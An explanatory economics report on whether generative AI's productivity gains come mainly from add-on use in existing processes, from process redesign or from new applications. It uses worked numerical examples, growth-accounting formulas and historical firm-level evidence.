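# Productivity gains from adding AI to existing business processes, compared with redesigned processes and new applications

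## What adding AI to an existing process means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have used such software to write letters and code, summarise contracts and answer customers. Economists have tried to work out how much more those companies produce as a result. The effect depends partly on whether a company adds AI to a step of its existing work, rearranges the work around it, or sells something new that depends on it.

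Some people expect most of the economic value of AI to come from adding it to existing work, through many small improvements to software and routines that companies already have. Others think these improvements are minor and that the large gains will come from reorganised companies and new products. The two sides often mean different things by "value" and "adding AI", so this section first defines both terms using a small example.

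### A complaint about a kettle

An invented shop sells kettles online. A customer writes that her new kettle leaks and that she wants her money back. Five steps follow:

1. A clerk reads the message and decides what kind of complaint it is.
2. The clerk looks up the order.
3. The clerk writes a reply offering a refund.
4. A supervisor reads the reply and approves the refund.
5. The finance office pays all of that day's refunds in one batch.

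Ordered steps like these make up a process, or workflow. The simplest way to add AI is to keep all five steps and have a language model write the first draft at step three. This is add-on use, in which AI goes into one step while the other steps, the jobs and the approvals stay the same.

Process redesign changes the steps. The shop might let an AI system compare each message with the order record and pay any refund under £40 at once. Clerks would then see only expensive or disputed cases, and the supervisor would check a weekly sample instead of every reply. The customer would still get a refund for her kettle, as before.

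Some of that improvement has nothing to do with AI. The shop could have stopped requiring approval for small refunds years ago. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) presents a framework for planning and teaching redesign in which analysts simulate redesigns with AI alongside redesigns without it. The redesigns without AI use older methods, such as dropping steps, reordering them or running them in parallel. If a trial compares a redesigned process only with the old one, its estimate of AI's effect will include gains from these ordinary changes.

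A new application is a product or service that did not exist before and depends on AI. For example, a start-up could sell shoppers an assistant that reads their receipts, spots faulty or late goods and pursues refunds from the shops that sold them. An existing company, such as the kettle shop, could also build one.

Much of the literature uses different terms, taken from *Power and Prediction* (2022) by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto. Gaskell sets out their three definitions in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*. A point solution improves an existing procedure and requires no change to the system around it. An application solution creates a new procedure, also without changing the system. A system solution improves or creates procedures by changing the other procedures that depend on them.

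Add-on use corresponds to what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call a point solution, and process redesign to what they call a system solution. Their application solutions differ from this report's new applications, despite the similar names, because they sort uses by whether the surroundings have to change, not by whether a customer can buy something new. For example, if the shop runs a tool over all its complaints to find bad batches of kettles, that is a new procedure and so an application solution. This report counts it as add-on use because the shop has nothing new to sell and the rest of its work stays the same.

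New products can also be system solutions. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Power and prediction* interview, Goldfarb gives the example of an insurer that can predict which houses will have leaky pipes. A present-day insurer would use the prediction to adjust the price. A different kind of insurer would fit a monitor or repair the pipe, and charge less. This would be a new product, and it would also require the company to work differently. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) still contrasts point solutions with full redesigns of an industry, and gives the ride-hailing company Uber as an example of a redesign.

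### Who checks the work

Augmentation means that a person does a step with AI's help and checks the result, as when a clerk corrects a reply that AI drafted before sending it. Automation means that AI completes the step and nobody checks it, as when software sorts incoming messages and clerks work through the piles without checking the sorting.

Each of the three ways of using AI can be added to an existing process or be part of a redesigned one. Sorting messages automatically is add-on use if nothing else changes, and a redesigned process can still have a person checking every case. So a finding that automation saves more than augmentation, or the reverse, is weak evidence about whether redesign works better than add-on use.

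The label on a step can also mislead. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) counts human oversight as meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to challenge and overrule the system. A clerk who has thirty seconds to review each draft is mostly approving the AI's work, even if the step is labeled augmentation.

### Why an hour saved is not yet an hour's more output

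Labour productivity is output per hour worked. For a country, it is usually gross domestic product divided by hours worked, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains. For the kettle shop, it can be refunds completed per hour.

Say the shop employs three clerks and one supervisor, each for eight hours a day, which makes 32 paid hours. A clerk needs 20 minutes per complaint and so handles 24 a day, or 72 for the three of them. The supervisor needs 6 minutes per check and could manage 80. Now an AI drafting tool cuts the clerk's time to 15 minutes. Over the same 72 complaints the clerks save six hours a day between them, and each clerk can work a third faster. What that does to the shop's productivity depends on things the tool does not touch:

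| Situation | Refunds a day | Paid hours | Refunds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 72 | 32 | 2.25 |
| With AI, no extra complaints, same staff hours | 72 | 32 | 2.25 |
| With AI, no extra complaints, clerks' hours cut to 18 | 72 | 26 | 2.77 |
| With AI, a long backlog, same staff hours | 80 | 32 | 2.50 |
| With AI, a long backlog, each check takes 7 minutes | 68 | 32 | 2.13 |

In the second row, nothing changes because faster replies do not bring in more complaints about leaking kettles. The clerks may use the spare time well, perhaps by calling unhappy customers, but a count of refunds does not include that. In the third row, the shop uses the saved time to cut paid hours, and productivity rises by 23%. With a backlog, the clerks could now finish 96 complaints a day, but the supervisor can check only 80. She is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process, so a one-third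 gain for the clerks becomes an 11% gain for the shop.

The last row shows that if AI drafts take the supervisor just one minute longer to check, the shop completes fewer refunds than it did before it bought the tool, even though every clerk is faster. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the general case, tracking review time, the errors that slip past review and the rework those errors cause. It concludes that productivity estimates based on average time savings can overstate what organisations gain.

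Total factor productivity divides output by labour and capital combined, so it also counts the cost of the software. A rough version adds up the inputs at their prices. Before AI, 32 hours at £20 plus £60 a day for computers and rent comes to £700. In the third row, 26 hours cost £520. With the same £60 and, say, £40 a day for the AI tool, the total is £620. Output is unchanged, so total factor productivity rises by about 13%, against 23% for labour productivity. If the tool cost £120 a day, total factor productivity would not have risen.

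Measured productivity can even fall. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong gives the example of Amazon, which needs a website, warehouses and trucks to sell a product, and will in future also need a language model, servers and AI programmers to sell the same product. The national accounts would record more inputs for the same output. DeLong thinks this fall in productivity would be unreal, because shoppers gain from being able to ask for things in plain language and the accounts do not include that gain.

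### Three claims inside one

"Incremental improvement matters more" can mean at least three things:

- Add-on use yields more value in total than redesign and new applications do.
- Add-on use yields its value sooner.
- Established firms, rather than newcomers, collect the value.

Each could be true without the others. For example, factories first simply replaced steam engines with electric motors, and most of the gain came decades later.

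In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) finds that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that comparable uses across the economy would bring a growth boom. (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.) This offers some support for the total value of add-on use, but Bresnahan also thinks that spreading such uses so widely will take new innovations, which weakens the case for stopping at add-on use.

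The most direct case against adding AI to existing processes comes from Goldfarb and his co-authors. In their slides, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) locate the transformational opportunities in system-level solutions. The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes Goldfarb as saying that a company inserting AI into an existing system will usually get at best "what you've always done, but a little bit better". *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) agrees that AI inside familiar workflows captures only a small share of its potential. Its evidence is mainly the history of factory electrification, which shows that this pattern has happened once but leaves open whether AI will repeat it. However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also told VentureBeat that many opportunities remain for point solutions, and that there is "plenty of value" in smaller uses before new systems become worth building.

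There is more agreement on timing. In their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually even if its abilities advance fast, because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. Goldfarb also expects system change to take a long time, though he hopes to cut it from the forty years electricity took to ten or fewer. The National Academies note that generative AI often reaches users as a feature of an app they already have, which gives add-on use a head start.

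The main counter-argument is that redesign has become cheap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that electrification often forced firms to rebuild their plants, whereas a team can try a new workflow with AI agents at low cost. But a trial falls well short of adoption across a company, and the study acknowledges that its measures do not fully capture organisational redesign.

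Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow. They repeatedly find that the parts of a workflow AI speeds up are unlikely to be its bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already sped those parts up, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They also argue that in law and scientific research, competition can turn time savings into an arms race with no benefit to society. If they are right, adding AI to existing processes may bring gains soon, but those gains may be small.

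The claim about who collects the value is usually put in the business scholar Clayton Christensen's terms. A sustaining innovation improves what established firms already sell. Web Directions' *Is generative AI sustaining innovation?* quotes a definition of a disruptive innovation as one that creates a new market or enters at the bottom of an existing one and eventually displaces the leaders. Donnelly's *How disruptive is AI really going to be?* relays the argument that AI must be sustaining because the big technology companies have all rushed to adopt it, whereas incumbents tend to ignore a disruptive innovation until too late. This argument relies mostly on the definition of disruption. Incumbents can see a threat, respond to it and still lose. The Christensen Institute, which carries on Christensen's work, holds that AI can be sustaining or disruptive, depending on the business that uses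 it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb think incumbents win at point solutions, which add AI to an existing process, while start-ups have an advantage in system change because they have no old system to dismantle. UX Magazine (2026), drawing on a 2023 interview with Goldfarb, describes an obstacle to system change inside an insurer. Underwriters, who price risk, hold the prestige, and a strategy of preventing leaks would make them less central. So if adding AI to existing processes does turn out to yield the most value, incumbents will probably collect more of it than start-ups.

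In the same interview, Goldfarb says that many system changes arrive as a series of point experiments. This makes it hard to tell gains from add-on use apart from gains from redesign. If the kettle shop adds a drafting tool in one year and drops the supervisor's check two years later, gains measured in the first year would be credited to add-on use and gains measured in the third to redesign, even though the redesign might never have happened without the drafting tool.

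### What each kind of evidence can measure

Benchmarks and timed trials show whether AI can do a single task, and how fast. In the conference slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the standard warning that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Evidence about individual workers comes mostly from field experiments, which assign a tool at random among people doing their ordinary jobs. In the kettle shop, such an experiment would compare clerks with and without the drafting tool and find the one-third gain in speed. It would probably miss the queue at the supervisor's desk. It would also miss the effects of workers choosing whether to use AI, because the tool is assigned at random. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, uses this to explain why studies of workers mostly find that the less skilled benefit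 most, while economy-wide data show larger gains for the higher-skilled, who may be more likely to adopt AI.

Firm-level data, such as sales, payroll and accounts, does reflect the effects of work waiting in a supervisor's queue. But AI's effect is hard to isolate in this data because firms change much else while adopting it, and early adopters differ from firms that wait. Companies' own records often do not help. According to *When Does AI Augment Work?*, most organisations track usage, spending, productivity changes and headcount, but few look at how staff deal with unreliable outputs or unfamiliar cases. A firm's extra sales may also be sales lost by a rival, which the firm's own accounts do not show.

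Only figures for a whole sector or economy net out those transfers, and they are the hardest to attribute to AI. Narayanan's 2025 slides compare a headline figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI with an estimate that this use covered only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The resulting rise in labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain in those hours. Use has grown since, but the calculation assumes that workers turn the time they save into output.

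The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), used recorded output to compare how much each US sector's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with how heavily the sector uses AI. The two are positively correlated. The correlation more than doubles when he leaves out retail, but he warns that doing so means treading on "thin statistical ice". Sector totals also combine a shop that bought a drafting tool, a shop that redesigned its refund process and a start-up that sells refund assistants.

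## Theory: how savings on single tasks add up

Economists also take what AI saves on a single task and calculate what many such savings should add up to across a company or a country.

### The sum that favours small improvements

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity rises by roughly that activity's share of output times the percentage saving. If activities worth 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) cost 10% less, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

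This arithmetic fits the view that most of the value will come from small improvements, because a small saving on common tasks can be worth as much as a large saving on rare ones. A 10% saving on tasks that make up a fifth of the economy is worth 2%, the same as eliminating the entire cost of tasks that make up a fiftieth. A writing aid that helps a little in most offices can therefore match a system that transforms one small industry.

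Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate what AI will add. A draft of that work circulated in 2024, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reran its sum with inputs of their own. Both versions multiply four numbers:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
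| Share of those tasks where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Rise in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The two estimates are 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. The biggest factor in the difference is the share of tasks that AI could affect. Changing that share alone raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.7% to 2.1%. Also changing the share of those tasks where AI is profitable raises it to 4.6%, and the larger labour saving accounts for the rest.

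The two exposure figures measure different things. The 19.9% comes from researchers who judged, task by task, whether a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs draw on, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. That makes the 60% a poorer fit for the formula.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Both they and Acemoglu rely on a single study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that adopting it would be profitable in 23% of the relevant tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu holds that figure constant for a decade, while Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50%. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, gives an example that works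 out to a 24% annual fall in the price of the same graphics chip performance between 2007 and 2024. It is unclear whether computer vision is a good guide to language models.

To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averages two studies and leaves out a third, an experiment with programmers, because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it. Using the lowest and highest plausible value of every input, they get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, so the formula can't give a narrow range until someone measures the inputs better.

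The formula also makes assumptions that matter for the comparison with redesign. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it treats an hour saved as an hour put to use. The sum would count the six hours a day that the kettle shop's clerks saved as a gain even if nobody used them. If firms in a sector had cut the cost of many tasks and productivity had still risen far less than predicted, that would be evidence against using the sum this way.

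Neither column includes the value of products that do not exist yet, so the estimates cannot show that small improvements beat new applications. Acemoglu puts the value of cheaper tasks at less than 1% over a decade, which, if anything, counts against the view that most of AI's value will come from them.

### How one slow step limits the rest

Hulten's theorem lets savings on separate tasks add up as if the tasks had little to do with each other. Within one process they have a lot to do with each other, because the customer gets nothing until the last step is complete. Suppose a step takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, while the other steps take as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

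1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole process for several values:

| Share of time in the step | Step twice as fast | Step ten times as fast | Step takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Speeding up a step that takes 20% of the time can never make the whole process more than 1.25 times faster, however good the AI becomes. For a small improvement, the formula agrees with Hulten's, since the time saved is the step's share times the saving on that step. The two formulas diverge as improvements accumulate. Once a step that took 20% of the time has become ten times faster, it takes only 2.4% of the new total time, and making it ten times faster again speeds up the process by about 2%.

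The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that speeding up one doesn't affect the others, and that the company uses the time it saves. If a company adds AI to a fifth of its work and reports that output per hour has doubled, something else must have changed. Perhaps the company dropped steps, or the tool helped with more of the work than the company had counted. Results can also fall short of the formula's prediction, as when the supervisor in the kettle shop needed an extra minute to check each AI draft.

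Which task is the bottleneck depends on staffing as well as technology. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model AI tools that make people better at tasks without taking the tasks over. In their model, the economy's productivity depends heavily on tasks that few people do, because those tasks limit what the others can contribute. A better tool for a task that many people already do may therefore add little to productivity.

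### One request for several steps

The bottleneck formula treats AI as speeding up one step at a time. But a language model can carry out several steps in a row and return only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result (augmentation). AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain. The worker then checks only the last step, and the earlier ones count as automated. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She might ask AI for the draft report and let it find and analyse the data too.

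This simplified version of the model uses invented numbers. Each of the five steps takes 60 minutes by hand, or 300 minutes in all. AI can attempt the three middle steps. For each request, the worker spends 20 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result, and she repeats the request until it succeeds. AI has a chance *p* of getting each step right, so a request that covers three steps succeeds with probability *p*³, and she spends 20/*p*³ minutes on average to get a correct result.

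At *p* = 0.9, using AI on one step cuts the total from 300 minutes to about 262. Separate requests for the three middle steps cut it to about 187. One request for all three cuts it to about 147, even though it fails more than a quarter of the time, because the worker checks once instead of three times.

The best arrangement changes as AI becomes more reliable:

| Chance of success per step | Cheapest way to do the three middle steps |
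|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | By hand |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | Three separate requests |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | One request for two steps and one for the other step |
| Above 0.62 | One request for all three |

At each of these thresholds, the value of further improvement in AI jumps. Raising *p* by one percentage point saves about 2.2 minutes just below 0.62 and about 4.1 minutes just above it, because the improvement now counts three times in a single request. A company that judged AI by its returns just before a threshold would underestimate the value of the next improvement.

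Three separate requests are add-on use, since the worker still checks every step. The single request removes two checks, so it is a small redesign, although nobody's job changes. In this example the add-on version captures about three quarters of the total saving. That proportion depends heavily on how long a request takes the worker:

| Minutes per request | Three separate requests (total minutes) | One request for all three (total minutes) | Portion of the saving that separate requests already capture |
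|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 153 | 134 | 88% |
| 20 | 187 | 147 | 74% |
| 40 | 253 | 175 | 37% |

Adding AI step by step gets most of the benefit when people can check its work quickly. If checking is slow, most of the benefit comes from checking less often, so the case for redesign depends on how far the unchecked steps can be trusted.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Demirer and colleagues assume that the worker recognises every failure, that failures on different steps are independent, and that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They note that their mechanism still works if each added step requires some extra checking time. But if checking all three steps at once took more than about 49 minutes in the simplified example, three separate 20-minute requests would take less time. A wrong figure that the AI picked up while finding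 data may also be impossible to spot in a polished report.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI. When the two easy steps are next to each other, it does best to hand both to AI in one chain. By their figures, the change in order alone cuts total time from 28 units to about 24. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI the background research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, whereas a tutor does these tasks between exchanges with a student.

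Because of chaining, it can save time overall to give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at a step only 30% of the time, and a person does it in about half the time that repeated AI attempts would take. The step falls between two that AI does reliably, one of which is very slow by hand. If a person does the middle step, the chain breaks and the three steps take 35.4 units of time, compared with 15.6 if AI does all three.

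The predicted patterns appear in data on which tasks people already do with AI. Steps done by AI occur next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Similar steps are more likely to be done by AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps are too. Workflows use AI less when their AI-suitable steps are scattered than when the same number are clustered. If AI use had been scattered at random or unrelated to neighbouring steps, that would have been evidence against the model.

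One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of tasks, because the main database of occupations does not record it. Demirer and colleagues found consistent results when they repeated their tests on business processes that practitioners had documented in order. The evidence covers where people use AI but does not measure how much more they produce.

### What changes when jobs change

So far each worker's job has stayed the same, which Demirer and colleagues call the short run. In their long run, the company can also divide the steps differently among its staff, and it has to balance two costs. Broad jobs are expensive because the company pays for all of a worker's skills even while she does something simple. Their example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay. Narrow jobs require more hand-overs, which take time because someone has to explain what has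 happened so far. The university could hire a cheaper person to wipe the board, but finding and instructing that person in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

Another invented example shows how AI can change whether one job or two costs less. An expert task takes two hours and needs skill worth £30 an hour. A simple task takes one hour and needs skill worth £10 an hour. One person with both skills earns £40 an hour and costs £120 for the three hours. Two people cost £70 for the tasks, plus £45 for the hour and a half the expert spends explaining the work to the other, or £115 in total, so the company narrowly prefers two jobs. Then AI takes over most of the expert task, leaving half an hour of checking that needs skill worth only £15 an hour.

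| Arrangement | Hours worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, two jobs | 4.5 | £115.00 |
| With AI, same two jobs, same pay | 3.0 | £70.00 |
| With AI, one job, pay matched to the new skills | 1.5 | £37.50 |

Adding AI to the existing jobs makes output per hour 1.5 times higher. Merging the jobs then doubles it, because the hand-over disappears. Part of the final drop in cost comes from lower pay, which is a loss to the worker and doesn't raise productivity.

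With different numbers, the company would keep two jobs or split them further. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, so a trend in either direction could not refute the model. Testing this part of the model would require measuring hand-over time and the skill that checking requires, before and after a company adopts AI.

### Better work and decisions that have to match

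The calculations so far assume that AI saves time without changing the quality of the result. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers what happens when quality can change. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, a product requires several essential tasks, and poor work on one reduces the value of the others.

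Suppose a lawyer does four essential tasks, each at 80% of the ideal quality, and the value of her work is the product of the four. That gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41% of the ideal. AI then takes over reviewing documents, and does it exactly as well as she did. If she uses the free hours to raise each of her other three tasks to 90%, the value goes up to 58% of the ideal, a gain of more than two fifths. If AI reviews documents at only 50% quality, the value falls to 36%, and the client is worse off although the lawyer is doing better work than ever. (These numbers are invented too.)

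In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a focus mechanism, in which workers use the time a tool saves to do the remaining steps better. Because the tool improves the quality of those steps as well as saving time, the gain from a single add-on tool can exceed the limit in the bottleneck formula. This requires workers to have spare time and spend it on tasks where extra care makes a difference. A clerk whose employer doubles her caseload after adding the tool has no such time.

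Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that companies may need to adopt AI for several tasks at once, even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating the next. Their result comes from how workers spend their time, while Demirer and colleagues reach a similar one from the order of steps.

Gans proposes testing the O-ring account with data on how long people spend on each task before and after adoption, how good the remaining work is, and whether firms adopt AI in large steps. If workers had more time for the remaining tasks but did them no better, that would be strong evidence against the account. Few companies keep such records, so the focus mechanism is plausible but mostly untested.

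Quality can also depend on whether two people's decisions fit together. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model a retailer that decides what to recommend and what to stock. Without AI, one manager always recommends the bestseller and another always stocks it. AI then reveals the right product for each customer. Recommendations improve but now vary by customer, and a stock manager who doesn't hear about them keeps stocking the bestseller.

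How much this matters depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. In a modular company, good stock is worth something even when the recommendation is poor. Agrawal and colleagues cite the argument that Amazon works like this, since a customer may buy a second-best item that is available at once. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to its customers, is at the other extreme, because having the clothes in stock is worth nothing if the customer sends them back.

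The table uses invented numbers in their formulas. The bestseller is the right product half the time. In the modular company, a right recommendation is worth 4 and matching stock is worth 2. In the tightly linked company, the two are worth 9 together and nothing separately. A message from one manager to the other costs 1 and is needed only when the right product isn't the bestseller.

| Situation | Modular company | Tightly linked company |
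|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| AI, managers do not communicate | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI, managers communicate | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Adding AI to the recommendations without changing anything else gives the modular company a 25% gain and the tightly linked company no gain. Once the managers communicate, the tightly linked company almost doubles its value. People who see solid returns from simple additions and people who see none may therefore be looking at different kinds of company.

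A company that proceeds in small steps can end up with the worse structure. With AI but no improvement in communication, the modular form is better, so a company might loosen the links between its departments to make its new tool work. When communication then improved, it would be at 5.5, while a company that had kept its tight links would reach 8.5. In the model, the first company can change back, but in practice reorganising twice is expensive.

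Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI's predictions are perfect and that messages between managers are the only form of reorganisation. The version published in 2024 keeps the same conclusions. It would count against the model if tightly linked companies added AI to one decision, left communication as it was, and gained as much as modular ones.

### Why the gains can arrive late

If the larger gains come only after reorganisation, measured productivity may disappoint for years. It may even fall at first, according to the productivity J-curve, an idea that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors set out in 2021. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology spend time and money on new processes, training and software, and the accounts record most of that as a cost rather than an investment. Suppose the kettle shop's staff spend four of their 32 paid hours a day rebuilding the refund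 process, and refunds drop from 72 to 63 a day. Refunds per paid hour fall by an eighth. When the new process starts working, output rises and the rebuilding hours end, so productivity climbs quickly.

Demirer and colleagues present their thresholds as an explanation of the J-curve. The thresholds explain why improvements in AI can bring little gain for a while and then a lot, but not why productivity dips first. Reorganising is free in their model, so a better AI never raises a company's costs, and measured productivity can stay flat but cannot fall.

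The J-curve is also hard to refute early on, because productivity falls both in companies reorganising around a useful technology and in companies that have wasted money on a useless one. Later, companies that reorganised should pull ahead of those that bought the same tools and carried on as before. Researchers have measured J-curves in manufacturing, and one trial among start-ups varied only what founders learned about reorganising. If companies that reorganised around AI did no better after several years, the J-curve would no longer be a credible explanation for their low productivity.

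### A higher level or faster growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the bottleneck idea to the whole economy. They treat tasks as complements (an elasticity of substitution below one), so having a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Every task is then a weak link, and the scarcest one limits total output. With an elasticity of one half and fixed resources in each task, their formula gives the same speed-ups as the bottleneck formula. Making nine tenths of tasks ten times more productive then multiplies output by 5.26, and making them infinitely productive multiplies it by ten.

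They then ask where past growth came from. A company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. By their estimate, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines were doing in 1950, and those machines had still improved as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

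This supports part of the case for incremental adoption. In this account, most growth has come from automating tasks that were barely worth automating at the time. But the 87% also means that better machines on a fixed set of tasks contribute little, so a company that keeps AI in the same few steps should expect its gains to run out.

The estimate is preliminary, and some of its assumptions and methods are weak. Jones and Tonetti had to assume that the tasks firms automate are, on average, the ones where labour is expensive. They identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. They allow for new ways of doing existing tasks but not for new kinds of task, so the estimate again mostly leaves out new applications. Evidence that companies can readily replace a scarce task with more of a plentiful one would undermine the whole approach.

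They simulate a future economy in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines can do the last remaining tasks.

Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not a lasting rise in its growth rate. Growth is 0.68 percentage points higher for ten years and then returns to its earlier rate. A research tool that permanently raised growth by only 0.2 points would match that gain after about 33 years and exceed it afterwards.

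A Brookings working paper, *Generative AI at the crossroads*, illustrates each pattern with an invention. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology, and its effect lasted longer because each improvement set off a new round of inventions and reorganisation. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, meaning it made research more productive.

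These categories do not exactly match the three ways of using AI. A drafting tool in one step of a process acts like a light bulb, even if its AI improves every year, because the bottleneck formula caps the gain from improving that step. The same AI acts like a dynamo if it keeps spreading to more steps and leads to new products. Adding AI to existing processes could therefore contribute to lasting growth if companies keep extending its use.

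Baily and colleagues examined whether generative AI meets the definition of a general-purpose technology. The evidence that it keeps improving is strong. As follow-on inventions, they cite chat interfaces, assistants inside office software and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Estimates of adoption differ widely. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, whereas a McKinsey survey weighted towards large companies found 88% in late 2025. Baily and colleagues call the evidence that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope suggestive. That seems right, since the tests concern the kind of technology it is and provide little evidence about the size of its effect.

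The effect of a general-purpose technology, such as the dynamo, may also fade. Computers usually count as one, yet in Aghion and Bunel's figures US labour productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, then fell to 1.0% in 2008–2017. They suggest that a few dominant technology companies discouraged new competitors, and they worry that the same companies already control much of the data and computing power behind AI. If growth fell in the same way once most companies had adopted AI, that would be evidence against a lasting effect.

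Using AI in research is the strongest candidate for permanently faster growth, but Aghion and Bunel leave it out of their 0.68-point estimate because they cannot quantify it. Slow steps still limit the pace of research. AI can propose millions of new materials, for example, but somebody has to make and test them.

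## History: small improvements and new products before AI

Theory alone cannot show how much growth comes from improving existing work and how much from replacing it. Evidence from earlier technologies includes national data on firms and the records of individual factories.

### Reading growth from job gains and losses

No dataset lists every product that American firms sell, so nobody can simply count the improved ones and the new ones. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, looked instead at how many people each firm employed. They used Census Bureau records on private firms outside farming from 1983 to 2013, and allowed for three sources of growth:

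- Own-product improvement, when a firm makes a better or cheaper version of something it already sells.
- Creative destruction, when a firm takes over a rival's product by making a better version.
- New varieties, when a firm sells something that nobody sold before.

Each source of growth should leave a different pattern in employment. *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a retailer. If it upgrades one of its shops, it may hire a few more people. If it opens a new shop and drives a competitor out of business, it gains a whole staff and the competitor loses one. Many small changes in employment therefore point to firms improving their own products, and many large ones to creative destruction.

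The data contain too many small changes to come from creative destruction alone, and too many large losses to come only from firms improving their own products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted a model until its simulated firms resembled real firms on ten statistics, including exit rates and the share of jobs at firms under five years old.

Their estimates for 1983–93 show how the parts add up. Over five years, a typical product had a 69% chance that its owner would improve it and a 31% chance that another firm would do so instead. The average improvement was 7.5%. In the model, customers switch readily to better products, so a product that becomes 7.5% better sells about 24% more. For every 100 existing products, about 12 new ones appeared, with only 31% of the average quality. Growth over five years, *g*, is then

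(1 + *g*)³ = 1 + (0.24 × 0.69) + (0.24 × 0.31) + (0.31 × 0.12)

The three brackets are own-product improvement (0.17), creative destruction (0.07) and new varieties (0.04). Together they give growth of about 1.6% a year, close to the measured 1.66% that the model had to match. The table repeats the calculation for each decade, using the exact estimates.

| Source of growth in total factor productivity | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
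|---|---|---|---|
| Own-product improvement | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Creative destruction | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New varieties | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Portion of the total that came from firms under five years old | 33% | 23% | 21% |

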